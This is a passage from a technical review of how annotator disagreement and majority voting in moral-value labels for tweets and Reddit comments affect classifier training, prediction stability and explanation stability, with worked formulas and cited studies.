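The hate-speech tweets had one such label, which was a tie, and the Hurricane Sandy tweets had none because every panel had three members. In total, about 3,900 of 6,335 labels were ties. Ties are especially important in the election tweets, most of which had panels of four. They make up slightly more than half of the moral labels on those tweets, even when labels from odd-sized panels are counted in the total.

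One annotator can remove a label that has exactly half the votes. Suppose two of four annotators mark a tweet as harm and no other label has two votes. If either of the two changes their mind, harm falls to 25% and the tweet becomes nonmoral under the fallback. The classifier is then trained on the same words as an example of nonmoral language. One annotator can also add a label, because a label with one vote out of four needs only one more.

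Labels from odd-sized panels can be just as fragile, since a label with two votes out of three or three out of five has the minimum required and disappears if it loses one. Results from a 2022 study by Liscio and colleagues suggest how common such labels are. They trained BERT classifiers on the Twitter corpus in several ways and checked what share of the panel had chosen each label that a classifier predicted correctly. Depending on the training and test data, between 37% and 44% of the correct predictions matched labels with less than 75% support. Almost all of these labels would have disappeared if one supporter had voted differently.

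The vote also determines which predictions count as errors. In the same study, between 50% and 80% of the classifiers' errors matched a label that at least one annotator had chosen. Many of these predictions would have counted as correct if one more person had agreed with that annotator. Liscio and colleagues warn that treating the majority's label as the standard could perpetuate a "tyranny" of the majority, which they consider especially dangerous for moral values.

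### How often another panel would decide differently

A simple calculation shows how much a voted label depends on who happens to be on the panel. Let q be the share of possible annotators who would mark a particular tweet as harm, and suppose that the panel is a random sample from a large pool. A panel of three gives the label if two or three members choose it:

P₃ = 3q²(1 − q) + q³

If q is 40%, this is 3 × 0.16 × 0.6 + 0.064 = 0.352. A panel of four gives the label under the 50% rule unless fewer than two members choose it:

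P₄ = 1 − (1 − q)⁴ − 4q(1 − q)³

For the same tweet, this probability is 1 − 0.1296 − 0.3456, or about 0.525. Adding a fourth annotator therefore raises the chance of a harm label from 35.2% to 52.5%, although nobody's opinion has changed.

Two independent panels of three disagree with probability 2P₃(1 − P₃), the chance that one gives the label and the other does not. For q = 40%, this is 2 × 0.352 × 0.648, or 45.6%. The table repeats the calculations for tweets that few or most people would mark as harm. The last column gives the chance that two members of a panel of three split, so that the third member's vote decides the label.

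| Share who would mark harm | Panel of three gives the label | Panel of four gives the label | Panel of five gives the label | Two panels of three disagree | One particular member of three decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 5.2% | 0.9% | 5.4% | 18% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 52.5% | 31.7% | 45.6% | 48% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 5.4% | 18% |

When a large majority of people agree about a tweet, a new panel usually gives it the same label. When 40% of people would mark harm, the chance that two panels disagree is close to its maximum of 50%. Adding annotators reduces this disagreement only slowly. With 25 annotators, the tweet would still get the harm label about 15% of the time, and two panels would disagree about 26% of the time.

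Panel size can also distort comparisons between topics. If 40% of people consider a tweet harmful, a panel of five, the usual size for Black Lives Matter tweets, would label it harmful 31.7% of the time. A panel of four, the usual size for election tweets, would do so 52.5% of the time. The voting rule could therefore account for part of any difference in the amount of moral language between these topics.

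The value of q is unknown for every tweet in the corpus, and it is hard to estimate from a few votes. For example, a panel of four splits evenly 35% of the time if q is 40%, and 26% of the time if q is 30% or 70%. The real panels were also not random samples, because different groups of annotators worked on different subjects. The calculation shows the effect of voting on a given division of opinion, but it does not estimate how many labels in the corpus would change with new panels.

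### When panels have different outlooks

Voting can also give similar texts inconsistent labels. Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, imagine a dataset in which the labels depend mainly on whether an annotator leans Democrat or Republican. Because annotators are assigned at random, some texts get mostly Democratic annotators and others get mostly Republican ones. The voted labels then reflect Democratic views on some texts and Republican views on others, and nothing in the texts indicates which.

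Suppose two nearly identical tweets celebrate the arrest of a police officer. The annotator pool is half Democrats, who would all label the tweets fairness, and half Republicans, who would all label them subversion. If a separate random panel of three votes on each tweet, the two tweets get different labels half the time. When they do, a classifier trained on both receives contradictory examples, even though every annotator was consistent. The same contradiction can arise between training and test data, where it limits how well any classifier can score.

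The political version of this problem may be less severe in the Twitter corpus, because few of its annotators were conservative. If three annotators were drawn at random from the 13 that Hoover and colleagues describe, conservatives would be the majority less than 4% of the time. Majority voting would therefore usually remove a distinctively conservative reading, which makes the labels more consistent but less representative.

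Annotators' habits can have the same effect as their politics. Chochlakis and colleagues noticed that one annotator of the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus marked authority more readily than the others, often because a comment mentioned an authority figure. Suppose this person always marks such comments and each of the others does so 20% of the time. A panel of three that includes this annotator would give these comments the authority label 36% of the time, compared with about 10% for a panel without them.

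### Language models given voted labels

Chochlakis and colleagues tested whether language models follow voted labels less closely than one person's labels. They gave each model a prompt with 45 labelled examples and asked it to label new texts. They kept the examples and their order the same, but took the labels from either one annotator or the vote. They then compared the model's answers with labels from the same source. They tested six models, including versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4o mini, on the Reddit corpus and on GoEmotions, a collection of texts labelled for emotion.

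When each model's scores for five annotators and the majority vote were ranked on the Reddit corpus, the vote never placed higher than fourth out of six, and it came last with three of the six models. Across both datasets, its average rank was at the 22nd percentile. Scores also tended to be higher for annotators who agreed less with the vote. Of 24 correlations, 17 were negative, although only six of those were statistically significant.

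These results fit the idea that voting creates inconsistent examples. Chochlakis and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to changes from one text to the next in the mix of annotators and in who prevailed, rather than to combinations of labels that no annotator had chosen, which the vote seldom produced in this experiment. The models could learn a consistent habit. After they saw labels from the annotator who favoured authority, their scores for that category rose in 11 of 12 tests, some of which included written reasoning that made the habit explicit.

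Another explanation is that the models' default predictions were closer to some individuals' labels than to the vote. When the team shuffled the labels so that the examples gave no information about which label fits which text, the vote still ranked only at the 33rd percentile. The test sets were also small, with at most 100 texts for each group of annotators, and the models did little better than chance on the moral labels. A smaller BERT-based classifier trained on voted labels outperformed all six models, so those labels do contain a learnable pattern. The six models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may make better use of the examples.

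### Weighting annotators by reliability

An ordinary vote counts every annotator equally. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that gives more weight to annotators who appear more reliable. It assumes that each text has one true label, which nobody observes directly. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that they give each answer when the true label is k. Let πₖ be the share of all texts whose true label is k, yᵢⱼ the answer that annotator j gave on text i, and θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) the probability of that answer if the true label is k. Then

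Pr(true label of text i is k) ∝ πₖ × Πⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

The symbol Πⱼ means multiplying over all the annotators of the text, and ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to sum to one.

Suppose that 20% of tweets express harm. One annotator marks harm on 90% of the harm tweets and 5% of the others, while two less reliable annotators each mark it on 50% of the harm tweets and 20% of the others. On one tweet, the reliable annotator marks harm and the other two do not. The probability that a tweet expresses harm and receives these three labels is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.045. The probability that it does not express harm and receives the same labels is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0256. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives a probability of harm of about 64%, although harm lost the vote two to one.

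Researchers do not know in advance how reliable each annotator is, so the method estimates this from the annotators' agreement with one another. It starts with provisional labels, such as those from a vote, and uses them to estimate each annotator's confusion matrix. It then recalculates the labels with those matrices and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

Skorski and Landowska applied a version of this model to the Twitter corpus. They estimated that the average annotator misses between 44% and 59% of the tweets that express a given foundation and wrongly marks between 6% and 13% of those that do not. For care/harm, the estimates were about 50% and 7%. If annotators made these errors independently, a majority vote of three would miss half of the care/harm tweets but wrongly mark only about 1.4% of the rest. Accepting any label with at least one vote would miss about 13%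 of the care/harm tweets and wrongly mark about 19% of the rest.

These figures depend on the assumption that each item has one true label. An annotator with a narrower idea of care will appear to miss cases, and one with an unusual but reasonable moral outlook will appear unreliable. Weighting can then reduce the influence of the annotators whose disagreement is most informative, while a careless annotator who usually agrees with the majority may keep more influence.

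The annotators' division into clusters creates a further difficulty. Ren and colleagues identified the clusters by linking annotators who had labelled at least 500 of the same tweets. The average annotator labelled only about a seventh of the corpus, while a few labelled much more.

Because the clusters share so few tweets, one cluster's frequent use of a label may reflect either its tweets or its annotators. Ren and colleagues conclude that they cannot estimate annotators' ability and tweets' difficulty on one scale for the whole corpus. Some weak links may exist below their cutoff of 500, but these would provide less evidence for comparing annotators and tweets across clusters.

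Skorski and Landowska's results show that researchers can still fit a Dawid–Skene model to these data, since annotators within a cluster share many tweets. They also added a language model as an extra annotator, which links the clusters if it labels tweets from all of them. Comparisons between clusters are then sound only if the language model is about equally accurate on every subject. Their Dawid–Skene model also uses a single estimate of how common each category is across the whole corpus, although this differs greatly between subjects. Annotators who mostly labelled the hate-speech tweets, where moral labels are rare, may therefore appear to have missed more moral content than they did.

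### Reasons to vote

Voting is effective against careless errors. If each of three annotators wrongly marks harm on one in ten harmless tweets, and their mistakes are independent, the voted label is wrong on only 2.8% of those tweets. If one annotator labeling "no justice, no peace" typed the code for degradation instead of the code for cheating, the other two would probably outvote them.

Experiments on other tasks also show that combining answers makes them more repeatable. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) had two separate groups of people rate the similarity of 353 pairs of words, with 13 ratings per pair in each group. Agreement between the groups, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.574 when they compared one rating from each group and 0.940 when they compared the averages of 13. Wong and Paritosh argue that researchers who use combined labels should report the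 agreement between combined ratings alongside the usual agreement between individuals, which understates the reliability of the combined data.

If r is the reliability of one rating, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k ratings as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). The average kappa for harm in the Twitter corpus is 0.30, and using that as r gives about 0.56 for the average of three answers. This is only a rough guide to the reliability of the voted labels, because a majority vote treats a narrow win and a unanimous one the same. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent formula for majority votes on yes-or-no questions, so the most direct way to measure the reliability of voted labels is to have new panels label the same texts.

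*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared labels from language models with those of three human coders. The models generally agreed more with the coders' majority vote than with individual coders. Combining the models' answers by vote also brought them closer to individual coders. Both results would be expected if voting removes individual quirks, although people and models can agree on a wrong label.

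Many applications also need a single label, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, although they favour modelling annotators individually. A program that sorts posts into moral categories, for example, has to assign each post to a category. Soft labels preserve the annotators' disagreement during training, but someone still has to choose a cutoff before the program can act.

Researchers do not need a single label for each text to measure how common a moral concern is. If 10% of people would see harm in each of 1,000 tweets, majority votes by panels of three would label about 28 tweets (2.8%) as harm, while 10% of the individual answers would be "harm". Researchers can avoid this distortion by using the individual answers directly.

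## How disputed labels affect what a classifier learns

Voting produces the same label whether annotators were narrowly split or unanimous, so the training program penalizes a wrong prediction equally in both cases. How much a narrow vote affects the classifier depends on how far one label can move the model, and on whether changes to many labels cancel out or move it in the same direction.

### One changed label in a simple model

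Logistic regression is simple enough to show the effect of one label with algebra. It gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a text. Let x be the text's features, a list with a 1 for each word that is present and a 0 for each word that is absent, and let w be the list of weights. The predicted probability of harm is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x)), where w·x is the sum of the weights of the words present. Training looks for the weights that minimise

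R(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ Lᵢ(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Here N is the number of training texts, and Lᵢ is the penalty for text i, which is −log p if the text is labelled harm and −log(1 − p) otherwise. The last term, called regularisation, discourages large weights, and λ sets its strength.

Suppose the voted label of one tweet changes from "no harm" to "harm". The tweet's penalty changes from −log(1 − p) to −log p, and the difference between the two works out to −w·x. The program now minimises R(w) − (1/N) w·x. At the old solution, the slope of R was zero. At the new solution, which differs from the old one by Δw, the slope of R has to equal x/N to balance the added term. For a small shift, the slope of R is approximately HΔw, where H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that measures how sharply R curves around the old solution. Solving HΔw = x/N gives

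Δw ≈ (1/N) H⁻¹x

Changing a label from "harm" to "no harm" produces the same shift with the opposite sign. For another tweet with features xₜ, the weighted sum of the features changes by xₜ·Δw, so the effect is usually largest on tweets that share words with the relabelled one.

The simplest case is a model with one word, no regularisation and no intercept (a constant that many models add to every score). Suppose the word appears in ten tweets, and h of them are labelled harm. The best weight makes the predicted probability of harm equal to h/10, so the weight is log(h / (10 − h)).

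| Tweets labelled harm | Weight of the word | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | −0.41 | 40% |
| 5 of 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 6 of 10 | 0.41 | 60% |
| 9 of 10 | 2.20 | 90% |
| 10 of 10 | no finite value | 100% |

With five harm labels among the ten tweets, the word has no effect on the prediction, but changing one label makes it evidence for or against harm. The approximate formula gives nearly the same shift. Each of the ten tweets contributes p(1 − p) = 0.25 to the curvature, so the predicted shift is 1/2.5 = 0.40. The total number of texts cancels out, so a rare word is just as sensitive in a corpus of 35,000 tweets as in one of 100. A common word is much less sensitive. If it appears in 1,000 tweets, half labelled harm, one changed label moves its weight by only 0.004.

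The approximation fails when the shift is large. Going from nine harm labels to ten should, according to the formula, move the weight by about 1.1, but without regularisation the weight grows without limit. Regularisation prevents this and reduces the shift in the balanced case.

### Finding the labels that reverse a prediction

Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, used a general version of this formula to search for small sets of training labels that, if changed, would reverse a given prediction. (The formula printed in the paper lacks a minus sign that the derivation requires.) Their method estimates how much each training text's label affects the prediction, sorts the texts by that estimate, and adds them to the set in order until the predicted probability is expected to cross 50%. They then changed those labels and retrained the model to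 check whether the prediction reversed.

On a hate-speech dataset, the method proposed a set of training texts for 99% of the test sentences, and retraining reversed the prediction for about 87%. Many of the sets contained less than 2% of the training texts. In a separate demonstration, the team deliberately mislabeled 1,000 of 9,632 training texts. The model then classified the sentence "We will never forget their heroism" as hate, and correcting the label of a single training text would have reversed that prediction.

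These sets are a worst case because the method searches for the labels with the most influence on one prediction. Changing the same number of labels at random would usually have much less effect. The results also vary by task, and on student essays, retraining reversed only about 40% of the predictions.

### Why the formula is only a guide for deep networks

The derivation assumes the penalty is convex, meaning it has a single lowest point, like a bowl. A deep network's penalty has many low points, and training may stop before it reaches any of them. Changing a label or the random seed can send training towards a different low point. The Hessian also has a row and a column for every weight, so computing its inverse for the 110 million weights of the smaller BERT is impractical.

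The formula still applies to part of such a network. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (2023) points out that many neural networks amount to an encoder, which turns the input into numbers, followed by a linear layer. If a developer keeps BERT's pretrained weights fixed and trains only a regularised output layer, the derivation holds with x as BERT's 768-number summary of the text. Yang and colleagues tested both this arrangement and models based on word counts. Changing a prediction typically took more relabelled texts with BERT's summaries than with word counts.

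Fine-tuning also changes the encoder, so one label can alter how the network represents other texts as well as how the output layer uses those representations. The formula omits the effect on representations, which could make the total change larger or smaller.

### Random and structured disagreement

Real disagreement affects many labels at once. If each label has the same chance ε of changing, and a share q of the tweets containing a word would otherwise have the label "harm", the expected share after the changes is

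q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε

For q = 80% and ε = 10%, this is 74%, and the word's weight in the one-word model falls from 1.39 to 1.05. Random changes weaken the evidence that the word provides, but on average they reverse it only if more than half the labels change.

Label changes in opposite directions cancel out reliably only across many texts. Suppose a word appears in ten tweets, five of them labelled harm, and each label has a 10% chance of changing. There is a 54% chance that unequal numbers of labels change in each direction, which gives the word a weight it would not otherwise have. This is more likely to happen with rare labels such as purity than with common ones.

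Label changes that favour one direction do not cancel out, however many texts there are. In a hypothetical corpus of 5,000 tweets, the word "officer" appears in 100, of which 70 are labelled "harm". If 100 labels change at random, about two of them will be on tweets about officers, and the weight of "officer" will fall from 0.85 to about 0.81. If 40 of the 100 changes instead remove "harm" from tweets about officers, because an annotator who sympathises with the police cast the deciding votes, the word will have 30 harm labels out of 100 and a weight of −0.85. Both cases change 2% of the labels, but in the second the classifier treats "officer" as evidence against harm.

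Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, studied mathematically and experimentally how the distribution of wrong labels affects a classifier's accuracy. When wrong labels are spread evenly over all texts and classes, an ideal classifier with c classes stays accurate until the share of wrong labels reaches (c − 1)/c, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. If each class is confused with only one other class, the limit is 50% however many classes there are. Accuracy can fall much sooner when errors depend on the features of the example. In experiments with artificial data, the most harmful errors lowered accuracy significantly when they affected only 10 or 20% of the labels.

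Labeling errors did the most harm on clear examples, far from the boundary between two classes. Enough wrong labels there create a new boundary in the wrong place. Errors on borderline examples mostly blur a boundary that was already uncertain.

The difference was smaller on photographs. Oyen and colleagues tested four training methods designed to resist wrong labels on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With 40% of the labels wrong, accuracy averaged 78.3% when the errors depended only on the class and 77.3% when they depended on the image. With 20% wrong, the gap was about 0.2 percentage points. The artificial data therefore show how harmful structured errors can be without establishing their typical effect.

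Disagreement on moral labels is partly systematic. Ren and colleagues' classifier predicts individual annotations better when its input includes who labelled the tweet. This information would not help if the disagreement were random. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) similarly treats each label as a measurement affected by the text, the annotator's traits and the context.

How much this structure harms a moral classifier depends on how close the disputed texts are to the decision boundary. An ambiguous tweet is probably near the boundary, where a changed label does less damage. But an annotator who readily marks authority, as one did in the Reddit corpus, may also change the labels of comments that most readers would consider clear. If that annotator often casts the deciding vote, the classifier may learn to treat any mention of an official as a sign of authority.

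### Memorising disputed labels

A large network can also learn a disputed label as an exception, without changing how it treats most other texts. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) gives a mathematical account of how this happens in a two-layer network trained on simplified data, with some of the labels changed at random. Each example in the data combines a signal shared by all examples of its class with random detail found in no other example.

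At first, the network learns the shared signal, so it classifies the correctly labelled examples well and gives the mislabelled ones their true class. Later, it memorises many of the wrong labels by using the random detail in the examples, which reduces its accuracy on new examples that contain similar detail.

Disputed labels affect what a classifier learns because training corrects it more for some texts than for others. In logistic regression, the correction from each text is proportional to the difference between the predicted probability of harm and the label, which is 1 for "harm" and 0 for "no harm". Suppose a classifier gives two similar tweets a 95% probability of harm, but one is labeled "harm" and the other "no harm". The difference is 0.05 for the first and 0.95 for the second, which is 19 times as large. As the classifier improves on ordinary tweets, the exceptions account for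 a growing share of the remaining correction.

A tweet with an unusual label may contain a username, a rare hashtag or an odd spelling that lets the network recognise it. The network can then reproduce the label without learning anything general about harm, but it may apply the same label to other tweets that share the detail. If two identical tweets have different labels, the network cannot tell them apart, so its best prediction is a probability of about 50% for each label.

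The paper presenting the 2025 theory also reports training a deeper network on photographs of aeroplanes and cars after changing 20% of the labels. Accuracy on the mislabelled photographs first dropped and later rose to 100%, while accuracy on new photographs stayed below that of a network trained on the original labels. Early in training, SHAP explanations highlighted wings and the outlines of cars. By the 81st pass through the data, they had become messy and often highlighted the background.

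According to the theory, stopping training before the later stage avoids most of the damage, and developers can estimate when to stop by tracking accuracy on held-out texts. Fine-tuning on moral labels may often stop early enough by accident. Mokhberian and colleagues, for example, made only five passes through their data. However, the theory covers only random errors and a two-layer network, and a pretrained language model may memorise faster or slower.

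A disputed moral label is not necessarily wrong. If a tweet received "harm" by two votes to one, a network that memorises the label becomes confident about an answer that another panel might have reversed. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, tested something close to this on 10,000 photographs, each labelled by many people. They drew one annotator's label for each photograph, trained on it for a set number of passes, and then drew again. Their penalty score, which is low when the model's probabilities match the annotators' answers, was 0.503 when they drew new labels on every pass, 0.605 when they kept each label for ten passes, and 0.669 for 50 passes.

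Networks that trained on the majority label throughout had a penalty of 0.728. Their accuracy was only about one percentage point lower than that of networks that received a new label on every pass, so training on the majority label mainly made the predicted probabilities worse. People agree about most photographs of cars and aeroplanes, so the effect could be quite different in size for moral labels.

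### Removing noisy labels from moral data

One response to disputed labels is to remove them before training. Mokhberian and colleagues (2022) tested two ways of choosing what to remove on the Twitter corpus, the Reddit corpus and a corpus of news articles.

Their first measure is entropy, calculated over all the labels on a text together, not separately for each category as in Falk and Lapesa's study. If cⱼ annotators chose label j, and P(j) is cⱼ divided by the total number of labels on the text, then

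entropy = −Σⱼ P(j) log P(j)

For the tweet about Freddie Gray's spinal surgery, four labels each have a share of 0.2 and two each have 0.1, which gives an entropy of 1.75. The maximum with the corpus's 11 labels is 2.40. The team removed the texts with the highest entropy, together with all their labels.

This measure can score agreement as disagreement. If four annotators all mark a tweet as both harm and cheating, its entropy is 0.69, the same as when two mark only harm and the other two mark only cheating.

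The second measure, the silhouette coefficient, applies to one annotator's label on one text. A pretrained language model represents each text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. Let a be the average distance from the text to the other texts with the same label. For every other label, the team computed the average distance to the texts with that label, and b is the smallest of these averages. Then

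silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.6, the silhouette is −0.33, so the text resembles texts with another label more than texts with its own. The team removed the annotations with the lowest values but kept the others on the same texts. The label "degradation" on "no justice, no peace" would probably have a low value, because similar tweets are more likely to have labels such as fairness or cheating. But a thoughtful minority judgement could have a low value for the same reason. Mokhberian and colleagues recognise a related risk and suggest adjusting the removal so that it does not mainly affect one group of people.

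After each removal, the team fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to predict the label with the most votes. They trained on 70% of the remaining data, tested on the other 30%, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. For comparison, they removed the same share of the data at random.

| Corpus | Removing annotations with low silhouettes | Removing texts with high entropy |
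|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Improved performance | Improved performance |
| Reddit | Improved performance | Small improvement |
| News | Improved performance | No improvement |

Random removal did not improve performance on any of the three. The paper presents the scores only in graphs, so the gains are hard to state precisely.

The news corpus shows why entropy depends on how a team collected its labels. Each annotator looked for one assigned foundation in an article and highlighted the relevant passages. If three people with different assignments highlighted the same sentence, its entropy seemed to show strong disagreement, although none had rejected the others' labels. A sentence that only one person highlighted had an entropy of zero, even if the highlight was a mistake.

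A more serious limitation is that the team removed the noisy items before dividing the data into training and test sets, so both sets became cleaner. Part of the improvement may come from an easier test set. Random removal controls for the amount of data but not for its difficulty. The silhouette results are especially hard to interpret, because the method keeps labels that match those of similar texts, and such labels are easier for any language model to predict. A fairer test would remove items only from the training set and score every classifier on the same unfiltered test set.

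### Agreement in the training and test data

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) varied the training and test data separately, using labels for offensive language rather than moral values. They collected 10,753 tweets about COVID-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter, and had five people label each one as offensive or not. They removed the work of annotators who often failed on clear examples, to reduce disagreement caused by carelessness.

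The team fine-tuned BERT on balanced sets of 900 tweets on which the annotators had voted 5–0, 4–1, or 3–2, and on combinations of these sets. To test whether the 3–2 votes contained any information, they repeated some experiments with random labels on those tweets. The scores below are F1 on test tweets with all levels of agreement.

| Votes on the training tweets | Number of training tweets | F1 with voted labels | F1 with random labels on the 3–2 tweets |
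|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 900 | 0.746 | |
| 4–1 | 900 | 0.734 | |
| 3–2 | 900 | 0.639 | 0.505 |
| 5–0 and 4–1 | 1,800 | 0.755 | |
| 5–0 and 3–2 | 1,800 | 0.723 | 0.684 |
| All three | 2,700 | 0.745 | 0.719 |

Labels decided by the closest votes were less useful for training but far from random. A classifier trained only on tweets with these labels scored 0.639, while one trained on random labels did about as well as guessing. Removing these tweets from the full training set raised F1 by only 0.01. A change of that size could come from the random seed, since Dodge and colleagues found much larger variation between seeds on general English tasks with a similar number of examples.

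Agreement in the test data made a much larger difference:

| Votes on the training tweets | F1 on 5–0 test tweets | F1 on 4–1 test tweets | F1 on 3–2 test tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.847 | 0.763 | 0.552 |
| 5–0 and 4–1 | 0.860 | 0.768 | 0.574 |
| 3–2 | 0.662 | 0.639 | 0.567 |

A classifier trained on unanimous tweets scored 0.847 on other unanimous tweets and 0.552 on the most disputed ones. A team could therefore raise its score considerably by removing disputed tweets from the test set, without changing the classifier. The easier test could plausibly explain much of the improvement that Mokhberian and colleagues found, although the two studies used different labels.

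Training on disputed tweets did little to help the classifier label other disputed tweets. On test tweets whose annotators split three to two, F1 was 0.567 after training on similarly split tweets and 0.574 after training on tweets with clearer votes. Some errors on this test set are unavoidable, because changing one annotator's vote on a tweet would have reversed its label.

Leonardelli and colleagues also found that classifiers did worse on disputed tweets in OffensEval, a public competition. They had five people relabel 1,173 of its test tweets and scored 81 of the submitted systems at each level of agreement. The average F1 was 0.915 on unanimous tweets and 0.656 on tweets that split the annotators three to two. At least four annotators agreed on more than 90% of the sample, so the overall scores mostly reflected performance on clear cases.

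### Accuracy and stability

Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the recorded labels. Stability is the share of predictions that stay the same after a change such as a new panel or a new seed. A classifier can be high on one and low on the other. On the hate-speech tweets in the Twitter corpus, a program that always answered "nonmoral" would be right about 90% of the time and perfectly stable, but it would never find moral language.

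Noisy labels can reduce stability before they reduce accuracy. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues gradually increased the share of wrong training labels and measured how many labels they had to change to reverse a prediction. As noise rose from 0 to 30%, that number clearly fell, but accuracy did not noticeably decline. The model had high confidence in some of the predictions that changing a few labels could reverse.

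*Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) measured how often changing the random seed changes individual predictions about toxic speech. The researchers fine-tuned a RoBERTa-based classifier 40 times, varying only the seed, and kept the 35 versions whose accuracy was close to that of a published model. At least two of the 35 disagreed on 34% of the test texts. That share can only grow as more models are added, so the average disagreement between two models, 8.3%, is easier to compare with other studies. For a second classifier with 16 retained versions, the two figures were about 24% and 7%.

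The models' predictions differed more from one another on texts that human annotators had also disagreed about. The models had no access to the record of that disagreement, so some texts were probably difficult for both people and models. But the predictions also often differed on texts that every annotator had labelled the same way, so disagreement among people cannot account for all of the instability. Many of the test texts came from datasets other than the one used for fine-tuning, and unfamiliar language may have made the predictions less stable.

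Leonardelli and colleagues found a similar relationship using five BERT classifiers trained on different selections and proportions of the same older data. Agreement among the classifiers correlated moderately (0.51) with agreement among the people who later labelled the tweets. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports a related pattern in prompted language models. Changes to the wording of the prompt mostly affected the labels of texts that human coders also found difficult, although the strength of this relationship differed between model families.

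*Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) distinguishes changes caused by a new seed from changes caused by a new set of training data. It cites medical research in which Riley and Collins redrew the patient data 1,000 times, retrained their models, and found that the risk estimates for individual patients varied considerably. Redrawing the annotators would be a different test because the texts would stay the same and only their labels would change.

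No published study of moral labels appears to have measured how often predictions on individual texts change with a new seed or a new panel of annotators. Mokhberian and colleagues used five seeds but combined the scores from all runs. Ren and colleagues divided the Twitter corpus into five parts, tested on each part after training on the other four, and reported average scores. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh redrew annotators' votes in one experiment, with between 5 and 50 votes per photograph, but compared average scores for different training methods.

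The figures for toxic speech cannot fill this gap. Moral classifiers have more categories, some of them rare, and annotator agreement on these categories is often low. This could make the classifiers' predictions less stable, but if a classifier seldom predicts a rare category, its predictions about that category will seldom change.

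## How explanations change when a classifier is retrained

Two classifiers that give a tweet the same label may rely on different words in it, so a researcher who trains only one sees only one of the possible explanations. Most of the evidence on how much explanations vary comes from other tasks, such as sorting news articles, where researchers retrained a classifier many times on the same texts and labels, changing only the random seed.

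### Why equally accurate models can rely on different words

Texts often contain more evidence than a classifier needs. Suppose the words "unarmed" and "beaten" always occur together in a set of tweets, and a linear classifier scores harm by adding up the weights of the words. The two weights could be 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2. Each pair adds 2 to the score, so the predictions are identical. An attribution would credit "unarmed" alone, both words equally, or "beaten" alone, and each would be correct for its classifier. Testing would not show the difference unless the test set included tweets with only one of the two words.

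Regularised logistic regression always gives weights of 1 and 1, because regularisation penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 for that pair and 4 for the others. In a deep network, the random seed can determine which of the possible solutions training reaches.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) describes the Rashomon effect as the existence of many approximately equally good models for the same data. Breiman, a statistician, named it after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the number of such models from how often they disagree about individual inputs, and also compares the attributions of pairs of models that predict the same class.

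A group at UCLouvain in Belgium has studied these differences in text classifiers. It calls models equivalent if they differ only in their seeds and their accuracies do not differ significantly. Equivalent models can still label some texts differently, so the group usually compares explanations only on texts that all the models label the same way.

Whether models count as equivalent also depends on the size of the test set. With 1,000 test texts and accuracy near 96%, the group's significance test allows a gap of about 1.2 percentage points between the best and worst models. With 100 texts, it would allow nearly four points. For a rare moral label with few test examples, models counted as equivalent could therefore differ noticeably in quality.

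### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The UCLouvain group explains predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. The method starts with the network's output for the predicted label and passes it back, layer by layer, until it reaches the words. At each step it divides a unit's relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. The basic rule is

Rⱼ = Σₖ [ aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ ] × Rₖ

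Here Rₖ is the relevance of unit k, aⱼ is the activity of unit j in the layer before it, and wⱼₖ is the weight of the connection between them. The fractions for each unit k sum to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

Suppose the output has a relevance of 1 and receives an input of 3 from unit A and 1 from unit B. Unit A then gets a relevance of 0.75 and unit B gets 0.25. If "cruel" supplied two thirds of A's input, and "joke" supplied the other third and all of B's input, "cruel" gets 0.50 and "joke" gets 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50.

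LRP needs further rules for the attention layers in networks such as BERT, so the group uses a version that Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf developed for these networks.

LRP involves no sampling, so it always gives the same scores for the same model and text, unlike SHAP when it samples. If LRP explains one text differently for two models, the difference must come from the models. However, LRP only approximates what a model does, so it could exaggerate the difference or hide part of it. It also gives each word a single score, which cannot show that two words matter only in combination.

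### Measuring the stability of explanations

Researchers use "stability" for several properties. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys the definitions and uses "robustness" only for how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The UCLouvain experiments keep the input fixed and change the model.

Their measure comes from Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, and is called the mean correlation with mean explanation, or MCWME. The researcher arranges the explanations of one text in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each word. For each model, the researcher computes the Pearson correlation between its row and the average of all the other rows. If there are m models, aₛ is the row for model s, and ā₋ₛ is the average of the other rows, then

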